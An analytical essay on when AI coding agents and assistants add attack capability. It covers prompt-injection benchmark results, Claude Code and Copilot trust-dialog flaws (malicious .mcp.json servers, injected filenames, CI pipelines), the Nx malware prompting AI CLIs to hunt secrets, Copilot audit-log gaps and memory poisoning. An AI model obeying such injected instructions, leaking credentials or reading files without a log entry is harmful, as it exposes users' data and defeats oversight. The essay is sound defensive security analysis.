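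Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's testing, gives recent attack success rates. One set comes from a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan developed with model developers and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. Gray Swan collected attacks from public competitions and chose 1,804 that worked well across different models. They cover 37 scenarios in which an agent writes code, calls tools or operates a computer through its screen. The attacks are meant to make the agent cause irreversible harm, such as by leaking private data or making an unintended payment. The table shows how often an attacker found at least one attack that worked.

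| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. The Claude models ran without safeguards specific to prompt injection, though other filters were on and could pass a request to an older model. The other companies' models ran with whatever protections their public versions include.

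The figures for Fable 5.1 rest on only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs, and they vary with the agent's task. After 15 attempts, attackers had succeeded in 4.1% of cases when the agent operated a computer through the screen, 0.3% when it wrote code and none when it called other tools.

Changing the set of attacks can also change the result. When Opus 5 came out, The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's test. The September card, with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, reports 4.8% for the same model. The Decoder also reported that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. Even if we treat those as 129 independent trials, a true success rate of up to about 2.3% would produce no successes at least 5% of the time.

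A fixed list of attacks may also overstate a model's robustness, because real attackers can change their wording when an attack fails. For coding agents, Anthropic therefore reports a second test using Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which learns from its results. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then had it make 200 attempts at each of those scenarios against newer models. Against Fable 5.1, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, with at least one success in 31 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic also has probes that inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. With these probes on, 2.05% of attempts succeeded, with at least one success in 18 scenarios.

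The ranking of the models also changes. Fable 5.1 did best on the fixed list, but Shade succeeded against it far more often than against the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, where the rate was 0.3% without probes. A company that chose a coding agent using only the fixed list might choose the one more vulnerable to Shade.

### When attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that the attacker learns nothing from a failed attempt that would help with the next one. The published results show that this assumption can be far from true. The last column below applies the formula to the average rate for a single attempt.

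| Test | Average for one attempt | Reported after repeated attempts | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.4% | 4.8% after 15 | About 6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer by its screen | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Over 99.9% |
| Fable 5.1, coding, without probes | 9.26% | 31 of 40 scenarios after 200 | All 40 |
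| Fable 5.1, coding, with probes | 2.05% | 18 of 40 scenarios after 200 | 39 of 40 |

The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat's account of its February 2026 system card. For Opus 4.6, the formula would predict a success rate of nearly 80% after eight attempts, but reaching that rate took 200. In a coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed.

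The gap arises because attacks succeed often in some scenarios and never in others, however many times the attacker tries. Suppose a flaw lets an attack always work against one target in every hundred and never against the rest. The average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who picks one target at random and tries 300 times still has only a 1% chance of succeeding. Whenever the chances differ between targets, repeated attempts against one target are less likely, on average, to succeed at least once than the formula predicts.

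Clustering protects a particular victim better than it protects all potential victims together. If the attacker in this example sends one email to each of 300 unrelated companies, the chance of reaching at least one vulnerable company is again about 95%.

But many companies use the same few models, so their failures may not be independent either. A commenter in the GitHub discussion compared this to an office staffed by identical clones who forget everything overnight, where a trick that works on one will work on the others. The same wording might succeed against most of the 300 companies or against none. The attacker can also get an account with the same model, test hundreds of versions in private, and send only one that works. The victim would see a single email, but it would be much more likely to succeed than the average suggests. Anthropic's tests of browser agents provide some support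 for this, since attacks that Gray Swan or others first developed against one model can still succeed against later ones when the extra safeguards are off.

Anthropic argues that its tests with repeated attempts favor the attacker, because a real attacker usually doesn't know how the victim has set up the agent and risks getting caught with each failed attempt. How much these obstacles protect the victim depends on the attacker's starting position. The ServiceNow attacker has to file each malicious ticket from an account that belongs to the company, and 300 of them would look suspicious. The GitHub attacker leaves every failed attempt on a public page. An outsider with an email address can use a new address each time, but an attempt counts only if the agent reads the message, and a filter that recognizes the wording will stop all 300 copies.

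## Does a user's approval put the attacker on the inside?

In the attacks on Copilot, ServiceNow and GitHub, nobody had agreed to let the attacker in, but makers of coding agents can sometimes say that the user did. When a programmer starts one of these agents in an unfamiliar folder, a dialog asks whether they trust the folder, and the agent is supposed to load the project's own settings only if they say yes. If those settings turn out to be malicious, the maker can argue that the attacker was already inside because the user had approved the folder.

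Suppose Ben, who writes software at Ana's company, copies a project from GitHub and starts Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in its folder. The project can include a file called .mcp.json that lists MCP servers, which are programs that give the agent extra tools. For a server that runs on Ben's laptop, the file contains the command that Claude Code runs under Ben's account to start it. That command could instead send Ben's passwords to the project's author.

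The author couldn't run commands on Ben's laptop before, so this attack isn't redundant. In the terms of the three-set test, the maker is claiming that Ben's yes added running commands to *P*(*s*), the effects the rules grant to the author. That could be true, since people let other people's programs run on their computers all the time. It depends on what Ben granted:

- Who receives the grant?
- What content does it cover?
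- How long does it last?
- What did Ben understand it to allow?

### Code that ran before the answer

If the attack happens before Ben answers the dialog, he hasn't granted anything, and Anthropic treats such cases as vulnerabilities. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), versions of Claude Code before 1.0.111 could execute a project's code before the user accepted the dialog. In *TrustFall*, a May 2026 report for the security company Adversa AI, Utevsky links this flaw to a setting that lets a project approve its own MCP servers. Anthropic's fix kept the servers from starting until the user accepted the dialog, but projects could still use the setting.

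Nizry's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* describes less direct routes that researchers at the software company Sonar found. Claude Code ran "git status", which lists changed files, before showing the dialog. Git lets a project's local configuration name a program to help find those changes, so an attacker could name any command there and Claude Code would trigger it. Anthropic stopped Claude Code from running "git status" that early, but version 2.0.50 still ran other commands before the dialog, including "git log". Nizry found that an attacker could run their own program by combining two settings, one that makes "git log" check signatures and another that chooses the program for checking them. Two features of Claude Code's own project settings also ran commands too soon. Anthropic had fixed all of this by version 2.0.71, in December 2025.

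The Git attacks require a slightly better starting position than the others. "git clone" doesn't copy the local configuration file, so the attacker has to get Ben to download the whole folder, for instance as an archive. Claude Code's project settings are included in a clone.

Microsoft's VS Code and the JetBrains code editors had the "git status" flaw years earlier. GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) describes another variation, in which Claude Code was only checking which version of Yarn, a tool for installing packages, was on the computer. That check could run a plugin from the project.

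In another case, Claude Code skipped the dialog because it mistook the attacker's folder for one the user already trusted. Git can keep several working folders for one project, with a small file in each that points to their shared data. Claude Code versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83 used this pointer to decide whether a folder was trusted, without checking that it was genuine. The security company Rapid7 explains in its entry for CVE-2026-40068 that an attacker could fill in the path of a folder the victim had trusted. Claude Code would then immediately run the project's hooks, which are commands set to run at particular moments. The attacker had to know or guess the trusted folder's path.

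### What the dialog told the user

In a case from September 2025, Anthropic issued a security advisory even though the dialog appeared on time and the user said yes. The dialog asked "Do you trust the files in this folder?" but did not make clear that a yes would let Claude Code execute those files without asking again. Anthropic rewrote the text. GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025) gives the advisory's title, which identifies the problem as an "Insufficient Startup Warning", and Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-37396* (2025) lists a severity of 8.7 out of 10. The high score suggests that Anthropic then regarded a yes from a badly informed user as less than full permission.

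Utevsky's TrustFall attack raises the same issue. It uses two files: .mcp.json, which defines a server with a dull name such as "linter" and contains the attacker's command, and a settings file that approves the server. When Ben presses Enter to accept the default answer, the command runs before the model has done anything. The whole attack is in the configuration, so anyone looking for a suspicious script won't find one.

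An earlier version of the dialog warned that .mcp.json could run code and offered to trust the folder with MCP servers turned off. In version 2.1, Anthropic replaced it with a "quick safety check" that asks whether this is "a project you created or one you trust". The new dialog doesn't mention MCP servers or offer to leave them off.

Anthropic declined the report. According to Utevsky, Anthropic holds that a user who accepts the dialog consents to the full project configuration, including both files. On this view, CVE-2025-59536 was a violation because code ran before the dialog, but if code runs afterwards, the boundary is working as intended. Utevsky accepts that Anthropic may draw the boundary there, but argues that users don't know what they are agreeing to. A reasonable person would think the question was about the code in the folder, but the server can read their SSH keys, cloud credentials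 and other projects.

The current dialog tells users more than the 2025 one, because it states that Claude Code will be able to "read, edit, and execute files here". A programmer should also know that a program running under their account can reach everything else in it. But the wording suggests that Claude Code will execute files as part of its work, so Ben could reasonably expect to give it a task first, and he gets no warning that a program the author chose is about to start.

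Utevsky also found that Anthropic was stricter about the bypassPermissions setting, which turns off Claude Code's requests for permission. When a project tried to use it, a second dialog appeared in red, with "No, exit" as the default. A project that started its own server triggered no second dialog, although the server can do harm without the model's cooperation. Anthropic replied that the settings operate on different surfaces and that the red dialog is an extra layer of defense. That may explain where the boundary is, but not why the more direct attack gets the vaguer warning.

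Google's Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI also start a project's servers as soon as the user accepts the dialog, and all three make yes the default answer. Gemini's dialog lists the servers by name, while Cursor's warns about MCP servers without listing them. Copilot's dialog is as general as Claude Code's. Google can therefore argue more convincingly than Anthropic that its users knew what they were accepting, although the attacker gains the same access to the computer.

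### A stranger's branch

In TrustFall, the attack is already in the folder when Ben approves the folder, but Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (2026) describes an attack that arrives months after the approval. The maintainer of an open-source project has trusted the folder containing their own code. A stranger then offers a bug fix as a pull request. To review it, the maintainer switches the folder to the stranger's branch, a separate version of the project, and opens Claude Code. The branch includes an .mcp.json file that defines a server called "playwright", after a popular testing tool, and the server's command gives the stranger a shell on the maintainer's computer. The maintainer doesn't have to type a request or even be signed in.

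Anthropic answered that this was "working as designed". It explained that a user who trusts a folder also trusts the repository's configuration and anything they later check out into the folder, including other branches. It cited VS Code's Workspace Trust, which doesn't show the trust prompt again when new content is added. Being signed in isn't a security boundary for local servers. A malicious change to a repository the user already trusts is therefore "outside the threat model of the trust prompt".

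Immersive Labs concedes that this is an accurate account of both products, but objects to the threat model because trusting a repository is different from trusting every branch that anyone opens against it. It proposes that Claude Code store a hash of each configuration file when the user gives approval. A hash is a short value calculated from a file's contents, so Claude Code could use it to detect any later change, name the changed file, and ask for approval again.

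The security company Mindgard had already taken a similar complaint to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in February 2026. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* reports that all three closed it without treating it as a vulnerability. Mindgard considers the behavior it reported a classic time-of-check to time-of-use mistake, where a program checks something once and keeps relying on the result after the thing has changed. The attacker might have stolen a contributor's access token, or joined the project long after Ben approved the folder.

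Anthropic told Mindgard that trusting a workspace means trusting its ongoing contents, and that users should rely on normal practices such as pull requests and code review. This advice is reasonable for changes that Ben's colleagues have reviewed and merged. It doesn't help Immersive Labs' maintainer, who is attacked while reviewing code. The maintainer could have read .mcp.json on GitHub's website before switching branches, but would have had to know that the file can run commands.

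### Copilot and a file name

Microsoft gave a similar answer about GitHub Copilot Chat, an assistant that works inside VS Code. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* reports that Copilot added the names of files in a folder to the model's prompt. Tenable's researchers gave one file a very long name telling any AI assistant to open it and follow the instructions inside. The instructions were to run a setup script, which sent a file from the computer to a website. The user could set this off by typing "hello", though it didn't work every time. In October 2025 Microsoft replied that the behavior fits the intended design of Workspace Trust and is not a vulnerability.

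Microsoft has a stronger case here than Anthropic does with the stranger's branch. Until the user trusts a folder, VS Code disables tasks and debugging there, both of which can run the project's code. If Ben has already trusted the author to run code that way, an author who gets Copilot to run a script has mostly found a longer way to do the same thing. Some of Copilot's actions also needed a second approval. Tenable points out that people may approve these quickly and that running a setup script looks normal in many projects, but Ben would at least have had a specific action to judge.

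The argument covers only people whose code Ben meant to trust. Microsoft's explanation referred to a user who adds a malicious file by hand, but Tenable notes that an attacker could put the file in a repository before the victim copies the repository. If a stranger's pull request added the file after that, Microsoft would have the same difficulty as Anthropic.

### The grant in each case

The table applies the four questions to these cases.

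| Case | Who receives the grant? | What content? | How long? | What did the user understand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code that ran before the answer | Nobody | None | It hasn't begun | The user hasn't answered |
| Forged pointer to a trusted folder | The authors of the other folder | The other folder | Still in force there | The question was about the other folder |
| Unclear warning in 2025 | The folder's author | The files in the folder | Until the attack, which can follow at once | Possibly not that the files could run |
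| TrustFall | The folder's author | Configuration already in the folder | Until the attack, which follows at once | That files could run, but not that a server would start |
| Stranger's branch | According to Anthropic, anyone whose branch the user checks out | According to Anthropic, anything that arrives later | Months or years | That the project was their own |
| Copilot and the file name | The folder's author | The folder's code, and perhaps its text | Until the attack, in Tenable's test | That they trusted the folder, and perhaps that a script would run |

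Code that runs before the user answers and the forged pointer are both escalations under anyone's rules. TrustFall is harder to judge because the attacker is the person Ben was asked about, and the malicious files were already there when he answered. The only doubt is how well he understood what he was approving. An experienced programmer who reads "execute files" may know well what could happen, while a beginner may not.

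The stranger's branch is different because even a perfectly informed maintainer might not have agreed. People review pull requests to decide whether to let a stranger's code in, so by the maintainer's rules, running commands is outside *P*(stranger) and the attack is an escalation. Anthropic's decision not to defend against the attack doesn't make it redundant, just as OpenClaw's exclusions don't make the attacks they cover redundant.

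### Pipelines with no dialog

Many teams also run coding agents in build pipelines, automated jobs that test or review each proposed change on a server, where nobody is present to answer a dialog. Utevsky found that Anthropic's official tool for running Claude Code on GitHub turns on a project's MCP servers automatically, so an attacker only has to submit a pull request containing a malicious .mcp.json file. In a demonstration on Adversa's own repository, a secret Utevsky had planted reached an outside website seconds after the job started. Anthropic's documentation confirms that Claude Code loads a project's servers without asking in its non-interactive mode and in most cloud sessions, because it can't show the dialog there.

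Anthropic places the boundary at the trust decision. In a pipeline, only the person who set it up could have made that decision, and they would have to have trusted everyone whose changes can start it. Google at least has the operator declare this trust. According to its *Trusted Folders*, one way to run Gemini CLI without the dialog is to set a variable stating that the workspace is trusted for that session. The operator does this knowingly, but may write the setting into the pipeline long before the stranger's branch exists.

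The attack can still be redundant. Pipelines often run a project's tests on every pull request, and a contributor can put malicious code in a test. If the tests run in the same job as the agent, with the same secrets, the contributor gains nothing from .mcp.json. If the job only asks Claude to read the change and comment on it, the contributor gains the ability to run commands there and take any secrets the job holds, usually including the credential the agent needs to call the model.

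According to GitHub's security guidance, which Mindgard quotes, a maintainer may have to approve the job before it runs if an outside contributor started it. GitHub advises maintainers to look especially carefully at changes to the folder that defines the pipeline. But .mcp.json is normally in the project's main folder, so a maintainer could follow this advice and still let the attack through.

### How often should an agent ask?

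The best argument for the vendors is that people trust a project because they want to use it. Ben will probably install, build and test it within minutes, and each of those steps can run the author's code with all of Ben's access. A better dialog about MCP servers would not protect him from a malicious build script. Some approval also has to be enough to let a project's code run, or programmers couldn't use these agents for ordinary work.

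The vendors can also point to code editors. Anthropic is right that VS Code doesn't ask again when a trusted folder's contents change. Zed, another editor, starts each project in a restricted mode that keeps the project's servers from running, but once the user trusts the project, Zed saves that choice between restarts.

Repeated prompts also have drawbacks. OpenAI told Mindgard that asking again after every change could cause approval fatigue, and that several tools might ask about the same change. Someone who has already approved many prompts is unlikely to read the next one carefully. Immersive Labs admits that some users would click through its proposed warning.

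Mindgard counters that these files rarely change once a project is set up, so most users would see no extra prompts in an ordinary week. That is an estimate, and a maintainer who switches between many branches might see more. But the agent could remember every version the user had approved and ask only about new ones.

VS Code is also a weaker precedent than Anthropic's reply suggests. According to Microsoft's documentation, which Mindgard quotes, users must confirm that they trust an MCP server when they add one to a workspace "or change its configuration". So VS Code does ask again about the kind of change that Immersive Labs exploited, even though it doesn't ask again about the folder.

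Cursor fixed a closely related flaw, CVE-2025-54136. It used to attach approval to a server's name, so an attacker could keep the name and replace the command. Mindgard reports that Cursor released the fix 13 days after learning of the problem. A researcher who publishes as felixbillieres later found the same weakness in two versions of Claude Code, the later being 2.1.63.

Anthropic follows a stricter rule for individual commands. According to its documentation, when Claude Code asks permission to run a command, it offers standing approval only if the prompt can show the user everything that approval would allow. The folder dialog can't meet that standard because nobody can show Ben what a stranger will write next year. The dialog is also harder to refuse because, as Immersive Labs notes, a user who doesn't accept it can't use the tool at all. Ben may therefore have accepted it only because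 he wanted to start work.

On balance, the vendors are right that agents shouldn't ask about every change to a trusted project. There is a much stronger case for asking about changes to files that can start programs, particularly when the change comes from someone who isn't allowed to alter the project. The argument that Ben will run the code anyway fails if he opened the code to decide whether to run it.

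### Changes since the reports

Anthropic has tightened several of these rules. According to its November 2026 documentation, a project's approval of its own servers has no effect until the user trusts the folder. Since version 2.1.207, this has also applied to a local settings file that earlier versions accepted without the dialog. Since version 2.1.257, Claude Code has ignored bypassPermissions in project files, even in a trusted folder, where it previously showed the red warning.

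Smaller changes followed in the autumn, according to Anthropic's list of releases. A code-review command now checks whether the user trusts the folder before it runs Git, which corrects the kind of mistake Nizry reported. A second folder added to a session needs its own approval before it can register plugin sources. Claude Code also withholds many of the user's credentials when a project's configuration tries to send them to a remote server, but a local server can still look for credentials in the user's files.

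Claude Code normally saves the user's trust decision for each folder, but according to Anthropic's security documentation, a decision made in the user's home directory lasts for only one session.

The other companies' responses vary. Google's dialog listed a project's servers when Mindgard examined it, but Gemini CLI didn't show the dialog again after the servers changed. According to Tenable's advisory, there will be no fix for the Copilot attack.

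Most of Anthropic's changes protect people who haven't yet accepted the dialog. Once Ben accepts it, the project's approval of its own servers takes effect, which is all TrustFall needs. The attack through the stranger's branch may have become a little harder. Anthropic's documentation describes a separate prompt for a project's servers in interactive sessions, although Immersive Labs reported seeing no such prompt in August. But in a folder the maintainer already trusts, the stranger could avoid that prompt by including in the same branch a settings file that approves the server.

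## Does it matter if the agent makes an existing attack cheaper or harder to detect?

The three-set test covers only whether an attacker could have achieved the same effect without the agent. It doesn't account for how long that would have taken, and the difference between ten minutes and ten weeks matters a great deal to the attacker and the company. Someone with a stolen mailbox password can in principle read every message, but will usually give up long before the end. An assistant that finds the useful messages in minutes could therefore increase the damage without adding any new effect.

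The test already depends to some extent on the resources an attack requires. Anyone with a computer could in principle decrypt a stranger's files by trying every key. A 128-bit key, which is a common length, has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, and trying them all at a trillion guesses a second would take about 10¹⁹ years. No analyst would put the contents of those files in *R*₀, because when we say that someone can bring about an effect, we mean with an amount of time and computing power that somebody could actually have.

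### The least cost of an effect

To include cost in the test, let *c*₀(*e*) be the lowest cost at which an attacker in a given starting position could achieve an effect *e* without the agent, and *c*₁(*e*) the lowest cost with the agent in place. An effect that cannot feasibly be achieved has infinite cost, so *R*₀ contains the effects for which *c*₀ is finite. The agent's contribution is the difference between the two costs. Since the attacker can ignore an unhelpful agent, *c*₁ is never higher than *c*₀.

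The cost includes the attacker's time, the skill required and the risk of detection:

*c* = *wh* + *k* + *pL*

Here *h* is the number of hours the attack takes, *w* is what an hour is worth to the attacker, *k* is the cost of acquiring the necessary skill or tools, *p* is the chance of detection, and *L* is what the attacker loses if caught. If the attack takes longer than the access lasts, its cost is infinite.

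Analysts rarely know *w* or *L*, which are very different for a teenager with spare time and an intelligence service. Reporting the hours, the skill and the chance of detection separately is usually more useful.

### Searching Ana's mailbox

The numbers in this example are illustrative. An intruder has the password to Ana's mailbox, which contains 40,000 messages, and the same password opens her assistant in a browser. He is looking for anything that would help him redirect a payment. Suppose the company has a 2% chance of noticing him in each hour he is signed in, or 10% in an hour when he downloads messages in bulk. The last column shows what happens if Ana changes her password after two hours, which locks him out.

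| Method | Time signed in | Chance of detection | Progress after two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open every message, at 5 seconds each | 56 hours | 67% | 4% of the messages |
| Search for likely words and open 1,200 results, at 10 seconds each | 3 hours 20 minutes | 6.5% | 60% of the results |
| Download everything and search it with his own AI model | 1 hour | 10% | Download finished |
| Ask the assistant 15 questions, at a minute each, and check 60 messages | 25 minutes | 0.8% | Finished |

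The intruder could already read all of these messages, so by the yes-or-no test the assistant is a redundant attack path. The assistant is only eight times faster than a keyword search. It is more than 130 times faster than opening every message, but that is the wrong baseline because *c*₀ is the effort required by the easiest method without the assistant. Downloading the mailbox takes little longer than using the assistant, but is more likely to get him caught.

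If Ana changes her password after two hours, an intruder searching by keyword never sees 40% of his results. When an intruder's time is limited, a faster method can affect what he gets as well as how soon he gets it.

If the intruder also uses the assistant to reach Ana's laptop or the salary database, he has escalated his privileges, no matter how long it takes, because her mailbox password alone would not give him access to either.

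### Copilot in a stolen account

Michael Bargury, a co-founder of Zenity, demonstrated this kind of saving at the Black Hat conference in August 2024. His tool, LOLCopilot, used Microsoft 365 Copilot from an account an attacker had already taken over. It read the victim's email and wrote messages to colleagues in the victim's style. Thurrott's *Security Researcher Demos Microsoft Copilot Flaws at Black Hat Conference* (2024) quotes Bargury's estimate that a hacker might spend days on one convincing email but could now generate hundreds in a few minutes.

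Microsoft's Phillip Misner replied that the risks were "similar to other post-compromise techniques", which is close to the airlock argument. His answer is fair about the kind of access involved, but it leaves out how much faster the attack had become.

One part of the demonstration may have done more than save time. Lazzaro (2024), in *Microsoft’s AI Copilot can be weaponized as an ‘automated phishing machine’*, wrote that Bargury got Copilot to reveal information the user had no permission to see, which would be an escalation. But the scorecard in Bargury's slides, Black Hat's *Living off Microsoft Copilot* (2024), lists something narrower, a bypass of data-loss prevention. Data-loss prevention restricts what people can do with sensitive material, including material they are allowed to open.

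The same scorecard lists getting in from outside as a failure. Bargury then showed that an outsider could control Copilot's answers by sending an email, so that an employee who asked for a supplier's bank details would get the attacker's. Later researchers went further, with attacks such as EchoLeak and Reprompt. In June 2026, *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) described a flaw that could have exposed emails and private files after one click, without a compromised account. These outsiders had no access to begin with, so they gained more than a saving in effort.

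The method Bargury showed for stolen accounts has changed less. Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (2026) describes attackers in a hijacked mailbox asking Copilot to continue a conversation with the chief executive in the victim's style and to leave a space for a malicious link. This illustrates the technique but is not evidence of how often criminals use it.

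Intruders can also succeed by searching files directly. In May, Microsoft (2026) reported that a group it calls Storm-2949 used stolen accounts to search companies' OneDrive and SharePoint storage for documents about remote access, and then copied files on a large scale.

Attackers increasingly have their own agents. In March, Microsoft (2026) had seen only early experiments with them, limited by reliability and operational risk. By September, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), Google had traced a campaign in which an intruder's agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. As these agents improve, *c*₀ falls, so the victim's assistant makes less difference even though the overall danger is growing.

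### What AI tools added to the Nx attack

In August 2025, malware tried to use AI tools already installed on its victims' computers. It came with Nx, a tool for building software that programmers install about six million times a week. According to *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025), attackers stole the token used to publish Nx packages and released malicious versions, which were available for four hours on August 26. When a programmer installed one, a script collected credentials and uploaded them to a public repository under the programmer's GitHub account.

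The script also looked for command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. It started any it found with options meant to turn off their requests for permission, and asked them to list files that might contain secrets, so that it could upload those too. But the script didn't need the AI tools for this, because it was already running under the programmer's account and could have listed the files itself with a few lines of code.

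The AI tools also worked badly. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* estimates that about half the victims had at least one of the three tools. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Gemini refused less often, but almost a quarter of its runs failed because by default it could read only certain folders. Some tools had no credit or valid login, and others searched only Nx's own folder and found 14 or 15 harmless files. Overall, the AI search stole data in under a quarter of cases. Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets in the 20,000 files it examined, while the attack as a whole leaked more than 2,000.

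GitGuardian (2025) found that the tools wrote the requested list on 95 (26%) of the 366 systems where the malware tried to use them. GitGuardian suspects that many of the tools on the other systems refused. Some refused explicitly, but the setup problems Wiz found could also explain a missing list.

The attackers were also still experimenting with the wording of their prompts. One version told the model it was an authorized penetration tester, someone hired to look for security flaws, and Wiz links that phrase to refusals. Another called it a file-search agent. These success rates come from a few hurried prompts given to the models of August 2025, and better prompts might have succeeded more often.

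Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes the attack on one company. The malware stole a developer's GitHub token, which an intruder used to obtain the credentials of a service account with access to the company's Amazon cloud. Less than 72 hours after the first theft, the intruder created an administrator role there, then shut down production servers and databases. The malware had also prompted an AI tool on the developer's computer to search for files, but the intruder reached the cloud through the stolen token.

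Wiz suggests that the AI tools offer attackers flexibility and may help malware avoid detection, but are less consistent. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* compares the technique to "living off the land", in which attackers use trusted programs already on the machine. Security software might block an unfamiliar script that searches the disk but ignore a coding agent that does this every day. The attackers also risked little by trying, since the rest of the script stole credentials whether or not the AI tools followed instructions.

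### Files that were hard to find

An assistant may save an intruder the most time when a company has given people access to files they don't know about. Varonis' *Your AI Assistant Is an Attacker's Favorite Recon Tool* (2026) gives examples such as project folders that nobody closed and SharePoint sites open to every employee. An intruder browsing by hand might never find a board presentation three levels down on one of these sites. Copilot can find it in seconds because it searches everything the account can open.

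Varonis sells software that removes excess permissions, and it supports this argument with plausible examples, not measurements. A keyword search might also have found the presentation, if the intruder had guessed the right words. But the point also applies to honest employees. Ana would not spend a week looking through shared folders for news of layoffs, but she might ask her AI assistant whether any are planned.

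If the company's rules forbid Ana to see the presentation, the sharing settings are wrong, and correcting them would stop her from reading the file with or without the assistant. The assistant makes that correction much more urgent.

### Reading a file without leaving a record

Varonis also argues that Copilot makes intruders harder to notice. An intruder who opens dozens of files leaves dozens of entries in the access log. If Copilot does the reading, the log shows fewer entries, all of them Copilot queries, which may not trigger older alarms. The targeted company still has a record, so detection is less likely but still possible.

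In July 2025, Zack Korman found a more serious problem, which he describes in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. When he asked Copilot to summarize a file and not to link to it, the audit log didn't record the access. This could also happen by accident. Korman says that Bargury had reported the same flaw a year earlier. Microsoft rated it "important" and fixed it in August, but didn't assign a CVE number or tell customers. heise online's *AI assistant* also reported that Microsoft had known of the flaw for months.

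If we describe the effect as "read the file", this flaw only made an existing ability harder to detect. But many companies, some for legal reasons, let employees read sensitive files only if the system records it. In that case the effect is "read the file without a record", which the employee isn't allowed to do. If the employee had no other way to do it, Copilot gave them a new capability.

Knowles (2026), in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, found that Copilot Studio also failed to log some administrative actions, including certain changes to agents' authentication and logging, for about four weeks in August and September 2025.

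Better records could eventually make intruders easier to catch. In June, Microsoft (2026) published a playbook for working out what data an AI system accessed and whether the access was authorized. If a company keeps the questions an intruder typed, they may reveal more about what he wanted than a list of the files he opened. But the playbook also covers agents that people can use without signing in, and TechInformed points out that investigators may struggle to connect such an agent's activity with a named person.

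### Memories that outlast the password

According to the system prompt that Bargury extracted in 2024, Copilot kept no memory of old conversations. It can now save facts between sessions, and an attacker can try to add false ones.

Microsoft found real businesses attempting this to promote themselves. Over 60 days, it identified 50 different prompts from 31 companies, with many of the prompts hidden behind buttons labeled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in to write a summary and remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft saw these attempts in links, and their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time.

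An intruder could do more harm with the same feature. Suppose an intruder in Ana's mailbox tells her assistant to remember that a supplier has a new bank account. Ana changes her password the next day, but the false detail stays in the assistant's memory, and a month later the assistant puts it into a payment request.

Intruders can keep their access for a long time without using an assistant. iCorps, an IT services company, warns that changing a password often leaves existing sessions open. Google Cloud describes a group that used stolen credentials and a backdoor to stay inside one organization for over two years, and took nearly a terabyte of data. If the intruder could keep reading Ana's mail in one of these ways, planting a memory in her assistant might only save him some effort.

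But a planted memory can go on influencing Ana's assistant after the intruder has lost all access. To test for this, the analyst has to specify when the effect happens, for example "change Ana's payments after she has shut the intruder out". If he couldn't have arranged the change through her mailbox, the memory gives him a new capability. It certainly gives one to an outsider who plants a memory with a link and never had Ana's password.

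### Why a saving is not an escalation

If any saving of an attacker's time or effort counted as privilege escalation, almost any useful tool would be a vulnerability. People install assistants to find things and write emails faster, and anyone who takes over their account gets the same benefit. Developers couldn't fix this without removing the features their customers wanted. A new model that wrote better emails would create a vulnerability even if nobody's access had changed. There would also be no obvious threshold, since an eightfold saving differs from a twofold one only in degree.

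This is a good reason not to treat a saving as a failed boundary, but it doesn't mean that savings are harmless.

Some rules limit how much a person can do. Suppose a company lets each support worker open 50 customer records a day, and an agent summarizes 5,000 for one worker in response to a single request. The worker was allowed to read any of those records, but not all of them in one day. If *P*(*s*) includes the limit, as it should, this is an escalation under the yes-or-no test.

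### Deciding what to fix first

Whether an attack is possible is the right test of whether a boundary has failed, but the effort it takes is a better guide to which risks deserve attention first. Microsoft makes a similar distinction for software flaws. Its *Security Update Severity Rating System* rates a flaw by the "worst theoretical outcome" of exploiting it, while a separate score, described in Help Net Security's *Microsoft Defender Vulnerability Management gets a smarter exposure score*, helps companies decide what to repair first.

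Microsoft also has separate rules for AI security and for harmful AI-generated content. The security rules make some allowance for how easy a flaw is to exploit, but not for the effort an assistant saves on something the attacker could already do. The content rules do count saved effort, because they cover output that would "significantly reduce the effort, expertise, or resources required" for harmful activities. This makes sense because instructions for making a poison may cross no security boundary, so they have to be judged mainly by how much they help. Bargury's mass phishing could therefore fall under the content rules even if Microsoft sees no security flaw in it.

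A saving matters most for ranking risks when it makes an attack worthwhile, which happens when the attacker's expected gain is between *c*₁ and *c*₀. Someone determined to read Ana's mail in particular will spend 3 hours and 20 minutes on a keyword search. But a criminal who has bought 500 mailbox passwords and works 40 hours a week can, at the speeds in the earlier example, search 12 mailboxes a week with keywords or 96 with the victims' assistants. Ana's company may therefore be right to treat the salary leak as the boundary failure and still spend more on preventing password theft.

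## Which controls remove the added capability?

If Ana's company stopped her assistant from reading her files, malware running under her account could still read all of them directly, though perhaps more slowly. Ana would also have a much less useful assistant. But the malware can only get salaries through the assistant, so it would lose access to them if the assistant stopped answering salary queries.

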